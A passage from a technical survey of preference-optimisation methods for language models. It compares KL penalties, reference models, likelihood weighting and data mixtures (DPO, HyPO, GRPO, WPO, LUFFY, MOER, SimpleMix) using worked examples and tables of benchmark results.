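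For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 25.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 28.4 | 30.9 | 7.75 |
| HyPO | 30.7 | 32.2 | 8.09 |

DPO lowered the MT-Bench score, while HyPO kept it almost unchanged. However, the chat version of HyPO also penalised length, adding 0.02 per unit of length to each answer's log-ratio, and the gain on AlpacaEval may come partly from this penalty. Fresh sampling also made training slower. HyPO took 18 hours on eight A100 processors, and DPO took three hours.

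The penalty should matter most when training reuses the same pairs, because DPO keeps widening the margin on a pair that has a single label. Song and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B for five passes over the summarisation data and found that HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did. They report only the KL divergence for this run, so it is unclear how much worse the summaries became.

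HyPO's win rate on summarisation remains below PPO's. The fresh responses in HyPO provide no information about quality, but the method needs neither a reward model nor PPO's second network.

### GRPO's estimator on stored responses

GRPO's penalty is $D=r-\log r-1$, with $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. The term $-\log r$ is the log-ratio that HyPO uses. Adding $r-1$ usually makes the estimate less noisy. Since $r$ averages 1 over the policy's own responses, the addition doesn't change the estimate's average over them. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains this by writing the average of $r-1$ as the difference in total probability between the two models, which is zero.

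On stored responses, $r$ need not average 1. For the optimal policy in the multiplication example, $D$ averages 0.32 over the policy's own responses, which is the correct value. Over the stored pair of A and B, it averages 0.56. The penalty can also push a response's log-probability up harder than it can push it down, because its pull is $r-1$, where a positive pull is upward. The pull in HyPO's formula is $\log r$.

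| Policy's probability compared with the reference model's | GRPO penalty $D$ | Pull from $D$ | Pull from HyPO's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 94.4 | +99 | +4.6 |
| One tenth | 6.7 | +9 | +2.3 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times | 1.4 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| A hundred times | 3.6 | −0.99 | −4.6 |

Responses with a large $r$ seldom appear among the policy's own samples because the policy has made them unlikely. A stored rejected response keeps appearing in training however unlikely it becomes, and training lowers its probability further, so the penalty on it grows quickly.

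MBPO, the method in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, uses this estimator with $\beta=0.1$. Suppose a program applies this penalty to every stored response alongside the advantage. At the first update on a batch, the advantage of −1 pushes a rejected response down with a strength of 1, and the penalty pushes it up with a strength of $0.1(r-1)$. The two balance at $r=11$, so the penalty stops the response's probability from falling further once it reaches one eleventh of its original value. For a chosen response, the penalty's downward push never exceeds 0.1, so it cannot stop the advantage's upward push of 1.

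A floor can be useful because MBPO's push on a stored pair does not otherwise weaken as the policy learns. But the floor is the same for a mildly flawed response and a terrible one, and it does nothing about responses not in the data.

The size of the penalty also depends on whether $r$ is computed for each token or for a whole response. MBPO's formula uses whole responses. If each of 100 tokens in a rejected response loses 10% of its probability, $r$ for the whole response is about 37,600, and so is the penalty. The response would reach the floor after a loss of only 2.4% per token. If the penalty is computed for each token, as in GRPO, the 10% losses produce a total penalty of only 0.58. MBPO's formula also places the penalty outside the sums over stored pairs and fresh groups, so it is unclear which responses the penalty covers.

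Restricting the penalty to fresh responses, as HyPO does, would avoid these distortions. But HyPO samples fresh responses to the same prompts as the stored pairs. MBPO samples them only for multiple-choice and yes/no questions, so a penalty on them would not directly measure drift in longer image descriptions.

### The right value with the wrong gradient

Fresh responses alone do not make GRPO's penalty equivalent to the intended one. Its average value is correct, but Tang and Munos prove that differentiating it gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two models in the opposite order. The penalty then pulls the policy towards imitating the reference model's responses. The best policy under this reversed penalty is

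$$\pi_{\mathrm{rev}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{c-r(x,y)},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the multiplication example with $\beta=0.1$, the intended penalty leaves response B with a probability of about five in a billion. The reversed penalty leaves it with 2.5%. The reversed penalty therefore preserves bad responses that the reference model often gives much more strongly, even when every sample is fresh.

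Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested whether this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with two versions of the penalty. The first put GRPO's estimator in the loss. The second subtracted the plain log-ratio from the reward, which gives the correct gradient for fresh responses. With $\beta=0.05$, the second version scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, therefore recommends putting the penalty in the reward until training libraries correct the loss version.

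For reasoning models, Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, instead advise keeping the penalty in the loss. A penalty in the reward penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, which they found didn't help when chains of reasoning were long and rewards were reliable. They apply the penalty to each token separately and correct its gradient. The two sides disagree about whether a token should be penalized for later divergence, but both reject the gradient of GRPO's usual estimator.

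Putting the penalty in the reward would not work well for MBPO's stored pairs, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the order of the two rewards. With rewards of 2 and 0 and $\beta=0.1$, the penalty would have no effect until the chosen response's log-ratio exceeded the rejected one's by 20. Beyond that point, training would favor the rejected response as strongly as it had favored the chosen one. Shah and colleagues used variants that don't divide by the standard deviation.

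None of the usual versions of the penalty gives the correct gradient when another policy wrote the responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the errors for samples from an older policy and finds that half the squared log-ratio, which has the same gradient as HyPO's formula, generally has a smaller error than GRPO's estimator. Weighting by the importance ratio can correct the gradient, but the ratio becomes very noisy for long responses, and it often can't be computed for stored pairs because the generator's probabilities are unknown.

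The penalty can stabilize training even when its gradient is incorrect. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles, using responses from copies of the policy that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training that was unstable without a penalty became stable with either GRPO's estimator in the loss or the log-ratio in the reward. Those responses came from recent versions of the same model, so the result may not extend to text from other models.

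### Is the KL divergence too weak?

Even a correctly measured KL penalty can allow large increases in the probability of a few responses. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is therefore too weak to prevent overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in the learned reward and its true quality falls. Their variant of DPO, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and also clips the margin.

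With this change, χPO restrains increases in a response's probability more than decreases, unlike GRPO's estimator on stored responses. When $z$ is large, the first term dominates, so the loss reaches its target with a much smaller increase in probability. When $z$ is close to zero, the logarithm dominates, so the loss behaves much like DPO's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy under χPO can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 21. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is about $e^{20}$, or 485 million.

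Huang and colleagues compared the methods on TL;DR, using only stored pairs. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, the difference is well within the random error. χPO does better when the penalty is weak or training goes on too long. A developer who can tune $\beta$ and stop at the right time may therefore gain little from χPO. It is more useful to developers who have no reliable way to check quality, because it protects them against a bad setting.

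The theoretical case is stronger. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which, with $n$ pairs, DPO's shortfall shrinks only as $1/\log n$ for any value of $\beta$, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. At these rates, going from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs would cut χPO's shortfall by 90% and DPO's by 40%. This shows that DPO can use data inefficiently, but it doesn't establish how often real datasets resemble the constructed problem.

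χPO and HyPO address the same weakness in different ways. χPO changes the score of stored responses and needs no sampling, while HyPO samples the policy to find drift. Their results on TL;DR are not directly comparable, because the DPO baselines alone differ by 11 points at the same $\beta$ and number of passes.

### Pairs on which the reference model is wrong

The reference model can also restrain the policy on the pairs where the policy should change most. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and calls them pessimistic. The pair of A and B in the multiplication example is pessimistic because the reference model gives B a probability of 0.5 and A only 0.2.

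Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO's margin is $\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Suppose $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$. The policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one, but the margin is already 2 and DPO's weight has fallen to 0.12.

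The proposed method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces the margin with

$$\beta\big(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\}\big).$$

The weight in the example is then 0.73. Nothing changes on pairs that the reference model orders correctly. The paper also abbreviates this method to HyPO, but the method uses no fresh responses and is unrelated to Song and colleagues' algorithm.

The size of the effect depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, one of the values in the paper's search range, the two weights in the example would be 0.495 and 0.502, so Hybrid-DPO would make a difference only when the reference model prefers the rejected response by a much wider margin.

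Pessimistic pairs made up about 45% of UltraFeedback even when the reference was a Llama model that had already been through preference training. With identical settings, the policy trained with Hybrid-DPO ordered 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and its answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval.

The paper's main gains are larger, but they also reflect a better reference model and an extra margin that every pair must reach. With Llama-3-8B, the full method scored 34.7 on length-corrected AlpacaEval, compared with 24.3 for DPO. Averaged over four AlpacaEval scores for Llama models, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points, or by 4.7 without those two additions.

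DPO's early loss of weight, which Yuan and colleagues call a failure, partly follows from the objective. A KL penalty allows the policy to keep preferring a response that the reference model strongly favours if the difference in reward is small. Hybrid-DPO removes that allowance, which changes the goal of training but is reasonable if the labels are reliable. If a label is wrong and the reference model is right, Hybrid-DPO pushes the policy harder towards the mistake, as the paper concedes. This risk matters for mixed data because stored pairs from other models may include both mislabelled answers and good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

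### A frozen or a moving reference

So far the reference model has been a frozen copy of the starting model. Some methods update it during training, which weakens the penalty over time. Suppose training reaches the optimal policy, the developer makes that policy the new reference, and training starts again with the same $\beta$. The second optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

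Replacing the reference model once therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$. With further replacements, the probability of the best response approaches 1, and the total distance from the starting model no longer has a fixed limit.

Zhang and Ba set the reference's parameters to a moving average of the policy's. After each update, the reference keeps a share $\eta$ of its old parameters and takes $1-\eta$ from the current policy. In their simplified model of training, under a steady reward gradient, the policy eventually stays a constant distance ahead of the reference while both keep moving. The penalty then slows the policy without limiting how far it can eventually move. With $\eta=0.99$ and a penalty that would remove 1% of the gap between policy and reference at each update, the policy would move at half the speed it would have without a penalty.

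Experiments have mostly favoured updating the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues found that in online DPO on mathematics, not updating the reference together with the generator risked a collapse in response length and lower validation reward. They suspect the cause is the unusual distribution of response lengths, which has peaks at very short and very long responses.

Using a moving reference, Zhang and Ba raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8 with GRPO to 53.9. On HotpotQA, where a 3-billion-parameter model answered questions with a search engine, the score rose from 29.7 to 45.8. These runs also used a more accurate KL estimator, so the moving reference may not account for the whole gain.

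Updating the reference model can also help when training on stored pairs. In a comparison by Yuan and colleagues, TR-DPO, which updates DPO's reference model during training, beat ordinary DPO with all four starting models, by 1.4 to 7.5 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval.

These results come from tasks with a verifier or from a single pass over stored pairs. A moving reference is riskier with a learned reward model, because the policy can drift toward responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. With stored pairs, a moving reference also prevents developers from computing the reference model's probabilities once and saving them. Each time the reference becomes a copy of the policy, every DPO margin on these pairs returns to zero and every weight to 0.5, so training pushes to widen the margin again on pairs that the policy has already learned.

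## Should a response count for less when the model would be unlikely to write it?

A penalty for diverging from the reference model restrains the policy as a whole. Developers can also adjust the influence of each response by multiplying its loss by a weight. Several methods base this weight on how likely the policy is to write the response. The idea comes from importance weighting, a statistical method for learning about one distribution using samples from another.

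### Importance weighting

Suppose we want to know how often the policy answers the multiplication prompt correctly, but we have only another model's responses. The policy writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the other model writes them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A and C are correct, so the policy is right half the time, but 90% of the responses we have are correct.

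The importance weight of a response is its probability under the policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the generator $\mu$. Here the weights are 0.25 for A and 5 for B, as in the earlier MBPO example, and 3 for C. Ten typical responses from the other model are eight copies of A, one of B and one of C. The correct ones have a total weight of $8\times0.25+3=5$, or 0.5 per response, which is the policy's true accuracy. In general,

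$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(y)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

for any quantity $f$, including a training loss, as long as the generator can produce everything the policy can.

The weight depends on which model wrote the response. Response B from the other model has a weight of 5, but identical text from the initial model would have a weight of 1, because the policy starts with the same probabilities as the initial model.

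The weighted average is correct in the long run, but it is noisier than an ordinary one because a single extra C adds 3 to the total. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 100 weighted responses in this example give about as much information as 29 from the policy.

### Why the correction fails for long responses

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose that at each of 200 tokens the generator chooses evenly between two words, while the policy chooses the first 60% of the time. Each token contributes a factor of 1.2 or 0.8. A typical response, with 100 of each word, has a weight of 0.017, while one with 120 of the first word has a weight of 56.

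About one response in 350 contains the first word 120 times or more, but these responses carry slightly more than half of the total weight. A batch of 128 responses usually contains none of them. The weight of a preference pair is even less stable, because it is the product of two responses' ratios.

Developers can reduce the noise by flattening the weights (raising them to a power below 1), but this makes the correction less accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) used flattened weights to retrain a reward model as the policy moved away from the initial model, which had written the labelled pairs. The exponent was 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into a weight of 1.014.

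With so little weighting left, most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the weighting. In single runs on summarisation, a larger reward model scored the PPO policy's summaries above the dataset's in 59.6% of cases. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds of training and 71.7% with three. But PPO reached 67.5% when Ackermann and colleagues changed only the KL penalty, to measure distance from a more recent policy.

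Importance weighting also requires the probability that the generating model assigned to each response. Ackermann and colleagues knew these probabilities because the initial model had written the data. They are unknown for most public preference pairs, and MBPO does not use importance weighting.

### Weighting pairs by the policy's own probability

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *WPO*, needs only the policy's probabilities. In the thought experiment behind it, the current policy repeatedly writes two responses to a prompt, and we keep only the pairs that already exist in the labelled dataset. Each pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities under the policy. WPO weights the stored pairs to match these proportions.

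For long responses, the products would be far too small to use. If every token has probability 0.2, a 200-token response has a probability of about $10^{-140}$. WPO therefore uses the geometric average of the token probabilities, which is 0.2 in this case. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{sg}\big(w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\big)\,\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big],$$

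$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac1{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

The stop-gradient keeps the policy from lowering the loss by making both responses less likely. The denominator inside the logarithm calibrates the weights. It is the average probability of a token drawn from the policy, with $v$ running over the vocabulary. Without it, even the policy's own responses would have low weights on prompts that allow many different continuations.

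Suppose the policy gives equal probability to two words at each step of its response to a narrow prompt, and to five words at each step of its response to an open-ended one. Suppose also that it gives every tenth token in the outside responses a probability of 0.001.

| Pair | Uncalibrated weight of each response | Uncalibrated weight of the pair | Calibrated weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
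| Policy's own responses, narrow prompt | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Policy's own responses, open-ended prompt | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Outside responses, narrow prompt | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Outside responses, open-ended prompt | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Calibration gives both of the policy's own pairs full weight and the outside pairs about a third as much. Without it, the outside pair on the narrow prompt would count for more than the policy's own pair on the open-ended one.

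These weights vary much less than importance ratios, but they no longer correct for how often the generator writes each response. Responses it writes often are already common in the dataset, and WPO does not divide by that frequency. Ackermann and colleagues show that WPO's weighting would be exact only if the generator had been equally likely to write every response.

### What the weights change

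Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on a Mistral model that had been trained only to imitate example conversations and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback. In the hybrid setting, the initial model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth and graded all six. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

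| Training | Mistral | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO, outside pairs | 20.6 (0.7) | 28.2 (0.5) |
| WPO, outside pairs | 24.4 (1.4) | 33.8 (1.3) |
| DPO, hybrid pairs | 37.9 (1.2) | 44.2 (1.2) |
| WPO, hybrid pairs | 42.0 (1.7) | 45.8 (1.3) |

WPO beats DPO by 1.6 to 5.6 points. Changing the data made a larger difference than switching from DPO to WPO, though the hybrid data also added responses from GPT-4 Turbo, the model whose answers AlpacaEval uses for comparison. For Mistral trained on outside pairs, more than half of WPO's gain comes from calibration, and WPO scored 22.0 without it.

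Zhou and colleagues also trained with WPO on the initial models' own responses alone. Llama did better with these than with UltraFeedback, while Mistral did slightly worse, much like the split that Sun and colleagues found between Llama and Zephyr. The hybrid data worked best for both models.

The probability of the rejected response mattered most. Weighting each pair only by that probability worked about as well as the full method, while weighting it only by the probability of the chosen response did worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. This is probably because lowering the probability of a response the policy would never write helps little, whereas raising the probability of a good response can help even if the policy seldom writes it.

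However, training Llama with WPO on the hybrid data lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 75.8% to 66.7%. Its accuracy after DPO was 75.1%.

Ackermann and colleagues found less benefit when they compared WPO with DPO on pairs written by the initial model, using four models for summarisation and two for chat. WPO did better in three comparisons and worse in three, by at most 3.3 points either way. This data had less mismatch for the weights to correct than UltraFeedback did.

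*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared the two methods on models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. The chosen responses were human recordings or speech from a stronger model, Qwen3-TTS, and the rejected ones came from the initial model. The table gives the percentage of words that a speech recogniser got wrong on two test sets, LibriTTS and SEED, so lower is better.

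| Model and source of chosen speech | LibriTTS: start | DPO | WPO | SEED: start | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 4.81 | 4.27 | 6.33 | 6.58 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.22 | 4.27 | 2.60 | 3.29 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 13.03 | 4.27 | 5.25 | 4.58 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 | 7.54 | 7.59 | 4.27 | 4.46 | 4.77 |

WPO had fewer errors than DPO in three of the eight comparisons. The difference was large in only one of them, where DPO had made the model much worse, and even there the model trained with WPO ended up worse than it started. Zhou and colleagues' result for rejected responses may explain why WPO helped so little. All the rejected speech came from the initial model, so at the start of training the weights depended mainly on the chosen speech.

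The DPO runs also used some weighting, because Vu and colleagues gave every method an additional weight that was highest for chosen speech of intermediate likelihood. In a separate test, DPO had a word error rate of 4.3% with this weight and 4.1% without it. These are single runs, so the difference could be chance, but they give no sign that weighting by likelihood helped.

### An expert's response among fresh ones

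Mixed-policy GRPO, which Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) developed for the LUFFY method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, applies a similar weight to individual tokens. LUFFY's stored data are demonstrations rather than preference pairs, so each mathematics problem comes with one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and no rejected solution.

The policy writes seven responses to the problem, and the expert's solution is added to make a group of eight. A correct response gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

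| Correct fresh responses, out of 7 | Group average | Advantage of the expert's solution | Advantage of each incorrect fresh response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | – |

When every fresh response fails, ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. If the group also includes the expert's solution, that solution gets a large positive advantage, which shrinks as the policy learns to solve the problem itself. With the separate averages that Tan and Li propose, a single expert solution would always have an advantage of zero.

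The GRPO loss also multiplies each advantage by a ratio. For an expert token, this ratio should be the policy's probability divided by the expert's. The expert's probabilities are usually unknown, and the two models may split text into different tokens, so Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1. The weight is then the policy's probability $\pi$, much as in WPO.

As a result, the policy learns mostly from expert tokens that it already expects. A token with probability 0.9 counts 90 times as much in the gradient as one with probability 0.01, even though the unlikely token may be part of the step the policy needs to learn. Yan and colleagues found that the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens, fell much faster than in training on fresh responses alone. Its responses became less varied, and it explored fewer alternatives.

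LUFFY replaces $\pi$ in the loss with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, a function Tan and Li also use. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the log-probability of an expert token, before multiplying by the advantage. MOER is a later method.

| Policy's probability of the expert's token | Plain imitation | Mixed GRPO without reshaping | LUFFY | MOER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
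| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

With reshaping, a token with probability 0.01 counts almost as much as one with probability 0.9. Yan and colleagues also argue that reshaping reduces the variance of the weights. Their argument depends on the original ratios averaging 1, but they no longer do once the expert's probability is set to 1, because no ratio can then exceed 1.

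LUFFY was tested with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on fresh responses alone gave an average score of 45.5, and adding the expert's solutions without reshaping lowered it to 44.4. Reshaping raised it to 47.8, and also removing the clipping on fresh responses raised it to 50.1. Neither change helped when the policy trained only on fresh responses. The result was sensitive to the reshaping constant, and 0.1 worked best of the five values tested. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduces LUFFY for comparison, also chose 0.1 after trying three values.

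LUFFY scored higher than the 48.2 that Yan and colleagues obtained with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. But that baseline may have been weak, since Limozin and colleagues later got a much higher score with the two-stage method and the same starting model.

### Shortening the expert's part

Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, argue that showing the policy complete expert solutions throughout training still limits its exploration. Their method gives the policy the expert's whole chain of reasoning for the first 50 updates, then gradually shortens it to the first 10%. The policy completes the solution itself.

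If the completed solution is wrong, MOER discards it and uses the full expert solution instead. This step, called rollback, ensures that every group has at least one correct response. Without it, training became unstable and the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 46.2.

MOER also treats the policy's completions as expert data, because the policy would rarely reach the beginnings they continue on its own. It reduces the weight of all these tokens only when the policy gives them a probability below 0.1. It gives familiar tokens more weight than LUFFY does, and tokens with a probability of 0.01 about a quarter as much. It also restores clipping for fresh responses, with a slightly higher upper limit than usual. When Zhong and colleagues made four updates on each batch of fresh responses, LUFFY's training collapsed, while MOER's remained stable.

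The policy's entropy stayed higher late in training than in a version that always used the full expert solution, but the evidence that this produced more varied solutions is weaker. MOER and LUFFY solved similar shares of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with up to 256 attempts at each problem. On a coding benchmark, MOER scored 38.3 to LUFFY's 33.8 despite having lower entropy, so higher entropy does not always accompany better performance.

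On the mathematics benchmarks, MOER scored 49.1 and Zhong and colleagues' reproduction of LUFFY scored 48.4. This difference is small, and Yan and colleagues had reported 50.1 for LUFFY with the same starting model and benchmarks. MOER led by more on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, averaging 59.0 to LUFFY's 57.3.

### Do the weights discard what stored data adds?

Developers often use another model's responses because the policy would not write them, so giving those responses less weight for that reason could undo the benefit of using them. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that, for Gemma-2-9B-it, the average calibrated WPO weight was 0.91 for Gemma's own responses and 0.54 for those of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Since WPO multiplies the weights of the two responses in a pair, a typical Qwen pair would count about a third as much as a typical Gemma pair,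 even though a reward model rated Qwen's responses higher.

The results for LUFFY support this objection when the expert's solution is known to be correct. Increasing the weight of unlikely expert tokens improved the score by 3.4 points. On a set of hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B received almost no reward for its own attempts and training failed, but its reward rose steadily when the group included expert solutions. Zhou and colleagues' finding also supports the objection for pairs, since the chosen response being unlikely was a poor reason to reduce a pair's weight.

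*InCo-DPO* avoids the choice by changing the responses. Qwen writes the first two, four or eight tokens, and the policy continues the response. In one example, Gemma refused to describe a specific event but gave a detailed account when Qwen supplied the opening "A few years ago". Wang and colleagues compared this method with another in which Gemma rewrites a complete Qwen response in its own words. For each prompt, they collected five responses and paired the best with the worst.

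| Source of the responses | Reward-model score | Average weight | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | – |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | – |
| Qwen's opening, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen's response, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 75.7 |

A few outside tokens gave Gemma most of the improvement in quality with almost no loss of likelihood. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also improved with DPO, scoring 50.6 with the method and 48.1 with its own responses. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their method but took the settings for training on the policy's own responses from earlier work.

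The last column is evidence against the objection. WPO gained 7.3 points over DPO on the rewritten responses, which were less likely under the policy, and only 1.2 points on the continued ones. Giving the least likely pairs less weight evidently did not remove the benefit of Qwen's better content.

For Llama, however, WPO scored 37.4 on the continued responses, 13.2 points below DPO on the same data. These responses had an average weight of 0.91, so down-weighting unlikely responses can hardly be the cause. Wang and colleagues suspect that WPO made Llama forget earlier training. Zhou and colleagues had improved the same model with WPO, so the training settings may also explain the low score.

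Vu and colleagues tried a similar continuation method for speech. The openings made up 40% to 80% of the expert's tokens, and a second stage used complete expert speech. When the expert speech came from recordings, the method reduced the damage that DPO did to CosyVoice, lowering its word error rate on LibriTTS from 4.59% to 4.26%. When the expert was Qwen3-TTS, the method raised the error rate from 3.27% to 4.27%, mostly in the second stage.

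## Which mixtures have worked best?

When one model continues a response that another began, that response mixes the two sources. A simpler approach is to put whole responses from both sources into one training set. The developer then has to decide how many responses to take from each source and whether a pair should contain one from each.

### One loss and equal shares

Li and Khashabi call the simplest version SimpleMix. Half of the pairs come from an existing preference dataset, and the initial model generates both responses in each of the others. SimpleMix trains on all the pairs using the ordinary DPO loss, with no extra term, weight or schedule.

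They tested it on two models with 8 billion parameters. Tulu-3-8B-SFT had only been trained to imitate example answers, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already had preference training. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. The responses in HelpSteer2 come from Nemotron and Mixtral models and from people. For the other half, the initial model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model with 27 billion parameters picked the best and worst. Every method made one pass over the same number of pairs. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores.

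| Training | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| DPO, stored pairs | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| DPO, initial-model pairs | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| HyPO | 18.1 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.3 | 17.8 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| SimpleMix | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The two sources scored within a point of each other in every column, so the mixture's gains did not come from diluting a bad source with a good one. For Tulu, the mixture beat the better single source by more than 5 points on both datasets. For Llama, it led by 4.0 points on HelpSteer2 but only 1.5 on UltraFeedback. A score near 29 can have a random error of about 1.6 points, so the 1.5-point lead may be due to chance. Li and Khashabi's headline figures are average gains of 6.03 points over single sources and 3.05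 over the two more complicated methods. Those averages match the Tulu results alone. The same calculation for Llama gives 3.0 and 1.8.

SimpleMix also had the highest average on eight tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following, though never by much more than a point over the next best method. Much of its lead with Tulu on UltraFeedback comes from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Training on either source alone lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.7 to about 58.7, while the mixture kept it at 63.6. It is odd that each source would lower the score when their mixture barely changed it, and with HelpSteer2 neither source lowered it. The drop may therefore reflect unstable runs rather than a general weakness of single sources.

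### Different strengths on different tasks

Li and Khashabi expected the model's own responses to help mainly on tasks with a checkable answer. To test this, they sorted the AlpacaEval prompts into 16 categories and compared the two single-source Llama models on four of them. The model trained on initial-model responses scored 5.7 points higher than the one trained on stored pairs for mathematics and 7.0 points higher for coding, but 2.9 points lower for creative writing and 3.3 points lower for personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain the difference.

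A possible reason is that a good story can take many forms, and the 17 models in UltraFeedback's pool produce more of them than a single model does. But the evidence for the split is weak. The 16 categories average 50 prompts each, and a win rate of 28% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points. The four differences are in the predicted directions, but none is clearly larger than chance would produce.

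Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a 10% share of the model's own responses to good stored pairs. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 80.8 to 82.2, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

### Is it the variety or the quality?

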